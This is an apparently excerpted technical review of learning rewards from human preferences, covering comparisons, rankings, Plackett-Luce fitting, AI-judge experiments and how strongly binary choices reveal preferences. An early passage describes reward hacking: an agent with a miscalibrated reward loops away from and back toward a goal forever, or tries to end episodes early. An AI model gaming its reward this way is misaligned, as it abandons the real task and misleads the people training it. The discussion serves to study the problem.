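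Training a policy on the exact advantage as if it were a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the highest possible total is 0 and the only way to get it is to choose a best action every time. Training can even become easier, because the agent learns immediately whether a step was a mistake instead of waiting for the outcome. In simulations on 100 small tasks, agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to preferences than from the true reward. This may help explain why the standard method works so well even though it describes people poorly.

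Errors in the fitted function are more dangerous. If it scores every step of the goal example 1.5 points too high, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 points and a step away earns −0.5, so driving one step away and back earns 1 point. The agent can repeat that forever and never finish. If the errors go the other way, the agent loses points on every loop, and an agent that is supposed to keep going will try to end the episode.

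Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs. They compared using the fitted function as a reward with choosing the highest-scoring action at each step. The second approach needs no further training and isn't affected by a constant error. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loop with the highest total reward correctly predicted which one did better. Adding early-ending segments reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

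The tests used small grid worlds and a program that followed the regret model, so we can't infer from them how often a large reward model would have this problem. The fixed-length episodes in the 2017 experiments would have avoided it.

### Telling judges what to judge

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors instructions that come close to describing the summed-reward model. They told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they saw. In Atari games, contractors were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. For a robot arm reaching for a target, the researchers also told them how to add up the moments in a clip: being near the target for a while and then far away was worse than staying at a medium distance throughout.

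People may be able to judge by either regret or summed reward, depending on what they're asked, so the delivery study doesn't prove that the 2017 contractors judged by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by trying to change how people choose without changing the reward they have in mind. In one experiment, they showed people each segment's calculated regret or summed reward, and people's choices then closely matched the corresponding model. Showing these values is only possible if the researcher already knows the reward function, but training people to follow one of the models also worked. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only for some models in some settings.

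However, when people had to apply their training to a new task, it failed to make their choices follow one of the models, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Clear instructions on whether to consider the future are an easy precaution for developers, but they don't guarantee that people will follow the model used to fit the reward.

### Whole responses and marked passages

The dispute over fragments mostly disappears for a chatbot that answers one question. Both responses follow the same prompt and are complete, so there is no hidden continuation. Knox and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, so the comparison is equivalent to one between segments of length 1. The policy still produces that action one token at a time, and in the InstructGPT recipe the reward model's score is applied only at the last token. The reinforcement learning algorithm therefore has to assign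 credit or blame to the parts of the response, which the reward model doesn't need to do.

When one comparison covers a long answer, it is hard to tell which part of the answer decided the result. If a judge compares two 400-word answers about a medicine and rejects one because it gives the wrong dose in the middle, training makes all of that answer's sentences somewhat less likely, including the correct ones. Over many comparisons, the correct sentences should also appear in winning answers, but it takes a lot of labels to average out the undeserved penalty.

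Judges can instead mark the faulty passage. Wu, Hu and colleagues did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). For long answers to questions, they trained separate reward models for irrelevant text, factual errors and missing information, and gave rewards during the answer, for example after each sentence, instead of only at the end. They reported better performance in automatic and human evaluations.

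Marking passages solves much of the credit assignment problem, but an omission leaves no passage to mark, so completeness still needs a judgement of the whole answer. Marking an error is also an absolute judgement. One annotator may mark every clumsy phrase while another marks only false statements, and these differences don't cancel as they would if each annotator compared two answers.

### Long conversations and agent runs

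A response affects the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form but doesn't mention which country they live in. One response guesses the country, and the other asks. A rater who judges only the response itself might prefer the guess because it contains an answer, but one who considers how the conversation would continue would probably prefer the question.

The usual training method treats each response as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, since rewards should add up over the whole conversation. It makes sense if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for future rewards, and the policy only has to pick the highest-scoring response each time. The computation is the same either way, but the advantage reading is valid only if judges considered the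 rest of the conversation, and a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether they did.

The problem is worse with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching the web or repairing software. Comparing two complete runs lets the judge see the outcome, but a run may contain hundreds of actions, and a single label doesn't show which of them were good. If judging time keeps growing with length, the label is also slow to produce. An agent could delete a useful file at step 12, recover from the mistake at step 80 and still win the comparison, and the label would then count in favour of the deletion too.

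Comparing single actions avoids this. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the judge sees two possible actions in the same situation and picks one. It suggests that such comparisons can be easier to collect than comparisons of whole trajectories and can provide a richer training signal. Because the situation is the same for both actions, only the action can explain the choice. This was not true of the single-frame test of 2017, where the two frames could come from unrelated situations.

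Comparing single actions is hard because the judge has to predict their consequences. Both actions start from the same situation, so the one with less regret has the higher expected total reward from then on. In their control experiments, Khorasani and colleagues had a program estimate that total and choose the action with the higher estimate, so the experiments didn't test whether people can judge single actions reliably. A person comparing two edits to a large codebase has no such estimate, and the edit that looks tidier may break something fifty steps later.

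A judge could also compare two continuations from the same point, each long enough to show some of the consequences of the choice made there. The right length again depends on the task. Two seconds is enough to see a simulated robot fall over, but a bad design decision in software may take hours of work to show up.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, language model developers had not yet widely adopted preferences over interactions with several turns. They expect the choice between summed reward and regret to matter more as models take on longer tasks. Luck will also matter more in these tasks. A judge who looks only at results will prefer a reckless shortcut that happens to work over a sensible plan that fails because a website goes down.

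## Is it better to compare two options or rank several?

The simplest comparison a researcher can ask a judge to make is between two responses. The researcher could instead ask the judge to pick the best of four or put nine in order. A long ranking gives a reward model more to learn from than a single comparison, though less than the number of pairs in it suggests, and it takes the judge more work.

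### Answers as choices from a set

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets many kinds of human behaviour as choices guided by a reward. Someone who demonstrates a task, compares two clips, pushes a robot away or turns it off has chosen one of several possible actions. A candidate reward becomes more plausible if that choice makes sense under it.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes the two parts of this framework. The choice set contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function maps each option to trajectories, so that a candidate reward can score it. For example, if someone can reach a robot's off switch, the options are pressing it and leaving it alone, and the grounding function maps these to the robot stopping and continuing.

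Researchers who infer preferences from behavior often have to guess which options the person had. If a person takes the long way round because a door is locked, a robot that assumes the door is open will conclude that the person likes the long way. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the researcher chooses which options to show.

The number of possible answers limits how much information an answer can carry. If all N answers are equally likely, an answer carries log₂ N bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

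| Question | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two is better? | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which of four is best? | 4 | 2 bits |
| What is the order of these four? | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| What is the order of these nine? | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

A ranking of four amounts to three choices in a row: the best of four (2 bits), the best of the remaining three (1.6 bits) and the better of the last two (1 bit). These figures are upper limits, because a predictable answer carries less information. If the Bradley-Terry model gives one clip a 99.3% chance of winning, the answer carries only about 0.06 bits on average.

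### Why a ranking of four isn't six separate judgements

If a judge ranks A over B over C over D, the ranking implies a winner for each of the six possible pairs. A ranking of nine implies 36. Many of these results follow from the others, so they shouldn't be counted as 6 or 36 independent labels. In the ranking of four, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat D, the other three results follow. Six separate comparisons could come out in 64 different ways, but four items can be ranked in only 24 orders. For nine items, the numbers are about 69 billion and 362,880.

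The implied pairs also share the judge's mistakes. Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, are equally good. If a judge compared A with each of the others on separate occasions, A would win all three comparisons one time in eight. In a ranking, A would come first, and so beat all three, one time in four, because once A has beaten B, its chance of beating C is 2/3, and once it has beaten both, its chance of beating D is 3/4. A judge who overrates A in one ranking therefore produces three misleading labels.

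### The Plackett-Luce model

To fit rewards to rankings, researchers mostly use the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Luce's choice rule that R. L. Plackett published in 1975. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on until one is left. At each stage, an item's chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

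For three items, the chance that A comes first is

P(A first) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B) + exp r(C)]

With A out of the way, the chance that B beats C is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. The chance of the whole ranking is the product of the two:

P(A over B over C) = P(A first) × exp r(B) / [exp r(B) + exp r(C)]

Longer rankings add more factors of the same kind, and with two items the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

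When a judge ranks three options whose rewards are one unit apart, the order is wrong about half the time. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.67, and B then beats C with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.73, so the correct order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The most likely mistakes are to swap the top two (0.22) or the bottom two (0.18), and a complete reversal has a probability of only 0.02.

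The same probabilities arise if the judge forms one impression of each item, with a Gumbel error, and then sorts the items by impression. Because all of an item's comparisons share that one error, they tend to be wrong together.

### How a near-copy distorts the rewards

The Plackett-Luce model assumes Luce's axiom that other options don't affect the odds between two items. This assumption fails when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a user asks for a dinner idea. Half of the judges prefer response A, a pasta recipe, and half prefer response B, a curry, so the odds are even. Now add response C, the same pasta recipe with one word changed. If all three have the same reward, the model predicts that each comes first a third of the time. But the judges who prefer curry will still choose it, and the rest will split evenly between the two pasta recipes. The curry then gets 50% of the votes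 and each pasta recipe 25%, so the odds of B over A change from 1:1 to 2:1.

As a result, the same judges produce different rewards depending on the question and the fitting method.

| Data and method | Fitted reward of the curry, relative to each pasta |
|---|---|
| Separate comparisons of two | 0 |
| Choices of the best of three | +0.69 |
| Full rankings, fitted with Plackett-Luce | −0.25 |
| Full rankings, split into pairs | 0 |

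If half the judges prefer curry and half prefer pasta, adding a second, similar pasta can distort the rewards. When judges only pick a winner, the two pastas split the votes of those who like pasta, and the curry looks better than it is. In a full ranking, those same judges put both pastas above the curry. The model gives the curry some chance of beating the second pasta in these rankings, so fitting it to the curry's losses lowers the curry's reward. Splitting the rankings into pairs gives the right answer here, since the curry beats each pasta exactly half the time. This matters in practice because a language model often gives similar responses when it answers the same prompt several times.

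### Rankings don't fix an absolute scale

Reward models trained on whole rankings learn only the differences between rewards, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) claims they learn an absolute scale. A constant added to every reward cancels at each stage of a ranking, just as it does in a pair, so rewards of 102, 101 and 100 give the correct order the same probability, 0.49, as rewards of 2, 1 and 0. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) relies on this cancellation to extend its method from pairs to rankings.

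The size of one unit of reward isn't absolute either. The model in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) divides every reward by a temperature, a number that sets how noisy the rankings are. With a temperature of 10, rewards of 20, 10 and 0 again give a probability of 0.49. Reward models usually fix the temperature at 1, so rewards are measured in units of the judge's noise. In the limit as the temperature approaches zero, the judge always gives the correct order, and the rankings contain no information about how far apart the rewards are.

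If judges become noisier when they rank longer lists, the gaps between the responses' fitted scores will shrink, even though the responses are no closer in quality. A developer who combines long and short rankings is then combining score gaps measured on different scales.

An absolute zero has to come from outside the rankings. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 to each ranking. But the other items are comparisons between two responses, ordered by how strong the preference was, so this zero means "no difference between the two responses" and doesn't show whether either one is good.

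### Best-of-four choices and InstructGPT's rankings

In its early work on language models, OpenAI had people compare more than two responses at a time. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four responses, which corresponds to the first stage of the Plackett-Luce model. For InstructGPT in 2022, people ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into all its pairs and trained the reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss.

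"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch. If the pairs from a ranking of nine responses had been shuffled into the rest of the data, the network would have trained on each response eight times in a single pass, which makes it easier to memorise the response instead of learning what made it better. Batching by prompt also reduces computation, because the network scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores for all 36 pairs, instead of scoring 72 responses.

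Splitting a ranking of nine responses into pairs produces six times as many pairs as splitting a ranking of four. The prompt with nine responses therefore has six times the influence on the reward model, unless the developer averages the loss within each prompt.

### What splitting a ranking costs

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses two ways of using a ranking. One maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of the full ranking. The other splits the ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT did. The analysis assumes that judges follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network.

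Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true reward as the number of rankings grows, but the full-ranking method has a lower asymptotic variance, so its estimates are more precise when there is a lot of data. The full-ranking method uses the actual probability of the ranking, while the split method multiplies the pair probabilities as if the pairs were independent. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.49, but the three pair probabilities multiply to 0.47. The split method also gives about 13% of the total probability to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

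Zhu and colleagues checked this in simulations with three features, rankings of four or nine items, and between 10 and 500 samples. Both methods' errors shrank as the data grew, but the full-ranking method had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine. Their guarantee for limited data looks worse for the full-ranking method as lists get longer, but they think this comes from a loose proof. They also found that a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward can fail under either method.

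The size of the advantage depends on the rewards, but we can calculate it exactly when all K responses are equally good and each has its own reward. Suppose we measure an answer's value by how many separate comparisons, spread evenly over the same K responses, would give equally precise rewards in a large sample. Then:

- Picking the best of K is worth 2(K − 1)/K comparisons.
- A ranking split into pairs is worth 3K(K − 1) / [2(K + 1)] comparisons.
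- A ranking fitted with Plackett-Luce is worth 2(K − H) comparisons, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

| Answer | Implied pairs | Worth in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ranking of four, split | 6 | 3.6 |
| Ranking of four, full | 6 | 3.8 |
| Ranking of nine, split | 36 | 10.8 |
| Ranking of nine, full | 36 | 12.3 |

The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine provide about a third as much information as 36 separate comparisons. To match the full-ranking method, a developer who splits rankings into pairs needs about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine. That increase is modest, and splitting handles near-copies better.

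Other researchers' results are also mixed. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) report in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* that Lee, Yi and Oh proved longer rankings can make learning more efficient if the items are well chosen, but found that splitting the same rankings into pairs worked better in experiments and needed less computing. Xu and Kankanhalli found that both models become fragile when preferences are almost certain, but proved that Plackett-Luce is the more robust of the two.

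In the first row of the table, picking the best of K options is never worth more than two pairwise comparisons, however large K is. With nine equal options, any given one wins only a ninth of the time, and the judge's choice leaves the eight losers unordered. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that the number of questions needed in the worst case to find an item close to the best grows at the same rate whether the judge picks from two items or many. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same for putting a whole set of items in nearly the right order. Learning does become more efficient when the judge ranks the top few items instead of only picking the winner.

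### Which options to show

How informative an answer is also depends on which options the judge sees. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair is most informative when each option has about a 50% chance of winning. If one option wins with probability p, a single answer provides p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the reward gap.

| Reward gap | Probability that the better option wins | Information about the gap |
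|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The logistic curve is steepest where two options have equal reward, so a small change in the gap between their rewards affects people's choices most there. About 38 answers on a pair with a gap of 5 provide as much information about the gap as one answer on an even pair. If a tenth of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, it takes about 300.

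Near-even pairs are also the hardest for people to judge, as with the similar-looking Cheetah clips in White and colleagues' study. The model also assumes that a judge's errors are random, but someone who can't see a difference may fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer response. Such errors don't average out, and the reward model will learn to reward length. By removing near-ties from its data, the HelpSteer2-Preference team gave up many of the pairs that are most informative in theory.

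A reward model may predict 50% for a pair either because it hasn't learned enough or because the judge has no clear preference. More labels help most in the first case. To find such pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained each network in their ensemble on a different random resample of the comparisons. Suppose three networks give clip A a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning. Their average is 50%, but they disagree, so the judge's answer would show which is wrong. If all three predict 50%, they have no disagreement to settle. The team generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those with the most disagreement.

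Choosing the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most did worse than random selection on some tasks. The judge in that test was a program with access to the true reward, so difficult pairs can't have confused it. One possible explanation is that three networks give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. Another is that their predictions differ most on strange behaviour that has little to do with the task, so the labels go to pairs that reveal little about it. The team would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the information, but left this to later work.

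Zhu and colleagues instead suggest comparing responses that differ in ways the existing comparisons have barely covered. For example, if most pairs so far differ in tone and few differ in factual accuracy, the next pair should contrast an accurate response with an inaccurate one.

Choosing sets to rank is harder than choosing pairs to compare because there are many more possible sets. From 100 responses, a developer can form 4,950 pairs, 3.9 million sets of four, or 1.9 trillion sets of nine. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) proposes an optimisation method for choosing sets when there are too many to list, and measures success by the share of pairs that end up in the wrong order.

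### An experiment with an AI judge

In August 2026, Katkuri and colleagues tested rankings using a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as a judge that doesn't get tired. It ranked still images of a simulated robot arm by how much progress they showed in opening a drawer, closing a door or pressing a button. After a warm-up period, each training run had 182 rounds of feedback with four questions per round, or 728 questions.

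The researchers tried rankings of three, four and five images. They fitted the rankings either in full or split into pairs, and compared both with ordinary pairwise choices. They also tested an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, in which the AI judge analyzes the two images in writing before picking one. This takes two calls per pair, or 1,456 per run. The oracle is a reference run that uses ground-truth feedback instead of the AI judge's. The numbers are success rates at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

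| Method | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking of 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Full ranking of 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Full ranking of 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Split ranking of 3 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Split ranking of 4 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Split ranking of 5 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Pairs, one call each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two calls each (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

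No method was best on all three tasks. The paper emphasises that at least one ranking size was competitive on each task, but a method with three chances to do well has an advantage over a method with one. The largest difference between full and split rankings was 26% against 7%, on the button task with five images. This difference was significant on its own (p = 0.045) but not after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.405). Five runs per method are too few to detect moderate differences, since the standard errors were as high as 22 percentage points.

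Still, four rankings of five images imply 40 pairs per round, while the pairwise method gets four. If the reward model had lacked comparisons, rankings should have won clearly. On the drawer task, pairs already did as well as the oracle, so there was little room for improvement. On the other two tasks, every method was far behind the oracle, so the limit may have been the accuracy of the AI judge's answers or how much a still image can show.

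The researchers also tried asking for only one ranking of three images per round on the drawer task, which cut the number of calls to 182. The average success rate fell to 49% with full rankings and 55% with split ones. Individual runs ranged from 0% to 85% with full rankings and from 0% to 100% with split ones. The pairwise methods averaged 89% and 92%. Neither differed significantly from the 49%, but with five runs this is weak evidence that one ranking can replace four comparisons. The number of calls also understates how much input rankings require, because each call includes more images.

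### The judge's effort

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* sums up the usual view that rankings carry more information but are harder for people to give. There is little evidence on how much harder. The studies by Zhu's and Katkuri's teams used simulated data and an AI judge, so they can't show how human accuracy changes as lists get longer. Zhu and colleagues cite psychological research on the limits of human memory and processing. It includes a recommendation by Saaty and Ozdemir (2003) to ask people about no more than seven options, a limit that InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded.

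Rankings mainly save reading time. To make five separate comparisons, a judge has to read ten responses and up to five prompts. To rank four responses, the judge reads only those four and one prompt. But sorting four responses by comparing them two at a time may still take five comparisons, and sorting nine may take 19. By the earlier calculation, those rankings are worth only about 4 and 12 separate comparisons, so judging separate pairs yields more per decision.

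This suggests that rankings make more sense for long texts than for short clips. A judge may spend several minutes reading a long answer, and a ranking yields more comparisons for that reading time. The clips in the 2017 experiments were short, so ranking them would have saved little viewing time, and a judge with nine clips would have had to remember or replay them.

By the same calculation, a ranking of five equally good responses is worth about 5.4 separate comparisons, so ranking has to be faster than five or six comparisons to save time. Roitman claims that it is faster than labelling all ten pairs, which may well be true but is the wrong comparison.

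The advantage also disappears if judges become careless. If ranking makes a judge's impressions s times as noisy as comparing pairs does, the ranking's value falls by a factor of s². A ranking of nine is worth 12.3 comparisons if the noise stays the same, but only 3.1 if it doubles. Comparing pairs would then be better, since nine responses make four and a half pairs. For the same amount of reading, a ranking of nine beats pairs only if the noise is less than about 1.65 times as high, and a ranking of four only if it's less than about 1.4 times as high. Katkuri and colleagues point out that people may struggle to give a full ranking when several candidates differ only slightly, and those are the cases where rankings should be most informative.

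None of this applies to lists that a program produces. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that picking out pairs wastes the other candidates, so they train image generators on whole groups of images for the same prompt. Their method uses scores from an existing reward model, so a longer list takes more computing time but no human effort. However, the list adds no new human judgements, and any mistakes in the reward model carry over to the image generator.

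Asking human judges to rank about four long responses to the same prompt seems reasonable, and it matters little whether the developer then splits the ranking into pairs. Whether to use rankings of nine depends on how much noisier people's judgments become, which a developer can measure in a small pilot. The same judges would rank some responses and compare others in pairs, then repeat part of the work a few days later. If they contradict their earlier rankings much more often than their earlier pairwise comparisons, the lists are too long.

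## Can a binary choice show how strong a preference is?

A single choice can't show how strong a preference is, but repeated choices between the same two options can give some idea, because people usually contradict themselves more often when the options are close. Suppose a judge picks A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and C over D in 99 of 100. The preference for C over D is probably stronger.

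A pattern of binary choices can show how strong a preference is if the judge's errors follow the distribution the model assumes, the data include repeated or similar comparisons, and the judge makes fewer errors on differences that matter more. Any of these conditions can fail even when one person makes all the choices.

### From choice rates to reward gaps

Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards turns a choice probability p into a reward gap:

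gap = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A choice rate of 73% therefore means a gap of 1, and a rate of 99% means a gap of 4.6. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if one person had fixed utilities and made errors that followed the model, many samples of every pair from that person would be enough to recover the utilities, apart from an added constant.

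The size of the gap depends on the assumed shape of the errors. The table compares Bradley-Terry with Thurstone's normal-error model. Both columns use a scale on which a 73% preference rate means a gap of 1.

| Choice rate | Gap under Bradley-Terry | Gap under Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 6.0 |

The two models nearly agree for rates below 90%, so few datasets could show which is right in that range. They differ more for strong preferences, which are the ones a developer would most like to measure.

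The estimated gap also depends on how many answers we assume are careless. If a judge picks A 94% of the time, the plain formula gives a gap of 2.8. If we assume, as Christiano and colleagues did, that a tenth of answers are random, the gap is 4.5.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that with many other kinds of error, choice rates would not show the size of a gap. For example, a judge who clicks the wrong button one time in ten will choose the preferred option 90% of the time on every pair, however strong the preference is. Bradley-Terry would give every pair a gap of 2.2.

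### When the judge never errs

A judge who always picks the option with the higher reward gives the same answers whether three responses are worth 2, 1 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0, so the choices show only the order. As Gölz and colleagues put it, they don't distinguish a strong preference from a tie that the judge broke arbitrarily. A judge who makes more errors when the rewards are closer provides more information than one who makes none, because the error rate depends on the size of the gap.

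The order of preference is enough for choosing between certain outcomes, but it may not be enough when chance is involved. Knox and colleagues show this with a small example in which an agent can either take a certain 0 or gamble, with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10.

| Value of a win | Average result of the gamble | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +0.5 | Gamble |
| 9 | −0.5 | Play safe |

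A judge who compares the outcomes prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether a win is worth 11 or 9. The preference data are therefore the same in both cases, even though the better policy is to try to win when a win is worth 11 and to play safe when it is worth 9.

If the judge's errors are logistic, their frequency could in principle distinguish the two cases. The judge would mistakenly choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it's worth 9. Nobody is going to collect that many labels for one pair. With outcomes of intermediate value added, estimating the gap would take far fewer labels, as it did in the earlier example with qualities three units apart.

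Binary choices can also measure strength when judges make no errors, if one of the options is a gamble. Suppose a loss is 10 units worse than the safe outcome. If the judge prefers an even chance of winning or losing to the safe outcome, a win must be more than 10 units better than it. The researcher can vary the odds until the judge is indifferent. Indifference at a two-in-three chance of winning would mean that a win is 5 units better, because 2/3 × 5 equals 1/3 × 10. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based their theory of utility on choices of this kind in the 1940s. The method requires judges to weigh outcomes by their probabilities, which people don't always do.

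Knox and colleagues' regret model avoids the problem in a similar way, because a judge who follows it gives different answers once the value of a win passes 10.

### One label per pair

Preference datasets for language models typically contain one label for each pair of responses, so the observed choice rate for the winner is 100%. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that fitting a logistic curve to this rate makes the gap between the two responses' rewards grow without limit. The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

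A few repeated labels don't reliably prevent an infinite fitted gap. Suppose the judge would choose A 80% of the time, which corresponds to a true gap of 1.4. Three labels will all go to A about half the time, and five labels about a third of the time, and in those cases the fitted gap is still infinite.

Infinite gaps would undo one of the usual safeguards in training. Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually penalize it for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength τ, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(gap / τ). With even starting odds and τ = 1, a gap of 1.4 makes A four times as likely as B, and a gap of 10 makes it 22,000 times as likely. With an infinite gap, the policy never produces B, however large τ is. A single label could therefore eliminate a response that the judge would have chosen one time in five.

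Azar and colleagues think that ordinary reward models mostly avoid this in practice because developers regularise them. Regularisation is any technique that stops a model from following its training data too closely, such as penalising large parameters. They consider direct preference optimization more vulnerable because it has no separate reward model to regularise.

Regularisation keeps the gaps finite, but it also helps determine their size. Suppose a developer adds a penalty of λ/2 × gap² to the loss for a single label. The gap that minimises the loss is then 1.6 if λ is 0.1 and 3.4 if λ is 0.01. The judge gave the same answer in both cases, so the difference in apparent strength comes entirely from the developer's choice of λ.

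Gölz and colleagues mention that reward gaps stay finite without regularisation if every response beats every other response at least once. Data with only one label per pair can't meet this condition.

Azar and colleagues' solution, identity preference optimization (IPO), trains the policy directly on the pairs and replaces the logistic loss with the squared error from a target gap. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), IPO in effect uses the same target for every pair. It therefore keeps gaps from growing without limit but does not measure how strong each preference is.

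### Obvious differences and important ones

Collecting hundreds of labels for every pair would give accurate choice rates, but a choice rate measures how reliably a judge picks one option over another, not how much the difference matters.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example with two pairs of responses in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. The responses in the first pair are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. A judge would reject the worse response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as equally large.

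The opposite mistake is also possible, because a judge without medical training may hardly notice that an answer recommends twice the safe dose. The rates in this table are made up to illustrate both mistakes.

| Flaw in the worse response | How much it matters | Choice rate for the better response | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious spelling error | Little | 99% | 4.6 |
| Obviously dangerous advice | A lot | 99% | 4.6 |
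| Slightly awkward phrasing | Little | 60% | 0.4 |
| Dangerous dose that looks plausible | A lot | 60% | 0.4 |

If a reward is defined as whatever explains the choices, these gaps are correct by definition. That definition is reasonable if the goal is only to predict choices. It causes problems when a training algorithm adds up the rewards, because fixing two spelling errors will then outweigh giving dangerous advice in one response.

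Whitfill and Slocum also collected the amounts people said they would pay for better responses, and found that the amounts didn't follow a logistic distribution. They take this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. It's weak evidence, because the model assumes that a judge's errors on a given pair follow a logistic distribution, not that the strengths of preference across thousands of pairs do.

### Two judges with the same answers

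Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem is that no training method using only binary choices between responses to the same prompt can always find the model that the judge likes best, however many choices it has.

The proof needs only two prompts and two models. Suppose model M answers a medical question better, model N writes a better cover letter, and the models are otherwise the same. The developer has to choose one of them, and two possible judges value the improvements differently.

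| | Value of M's better medical answer | Value of N's better letter | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 10 | 1 | M |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 10 | N |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Both judges prefer M's medical answer and N's letter. They also agree on the ranking of all other responses to every prompt.
2. Each question in the dataset asks for a choice between two responses to one prompt. The judges therefore give the same answer to every question, and asking more questions doesn't help.
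3. A training method that gets the same data returns the same model, whichever judge supplied the data.
4. If it returns M, it fails judge 2. If it returns N, it fails judge 1.

The problem arises even with a single judge, because the developer can't tell from that person's dataset which kind of judge they are.

The theorem shows that every method fails for some possible judge, but not that methods fail often or by much. It also depends on a trade-off between the prompts. If the developer could train a model that gives the better medical answer and also writes the better letter, both judges would choose it.

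Real training seems to involve trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimization, and 27% of them ended with a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell. Overfitting could explain some of this.

The theorem also assumes that judges never make errors. If both judges erred according to the logistic curve, judge 1 would choose the better medical answer more than 99.99% of the time and the better letter 73% of the time, and judge 2's rates would be swapped. With enough repeated labels, the two datasets would look different, so the theorem doesn't rule out inferring strength from errors. Whitfill and Slocum base their case against that inference on the spelling example and the lack of repeated labels.

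A different binary question, whether they would rather have both of M's answers or both of N's, would separate the judges even if they made no errors. Like the choice between a gamble and a safe outcome, it makes a judge weigh one gain against another. Whitfill and Slocum asked judges to choose between models that differed on only three prompts, but they suggest that choosing between two complete chatbots might take a judge weeks.

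### Different rewards, identical comparisons

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave the comparisons unaffected, assuming unlimited data and a control task with known rules. These include multiplying every reward by the same positive number and changing the rewards for steps that can never happen.

A less obvious one is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ to every situation and adds

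γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each step. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and γ = 1 means no discounting. Over an episode, the added terms cancel, in the same way that a hiker's climbs and descents add up to the difference in altitude between the start and the end. The total changes only by an amount that depends on where the episode starts.

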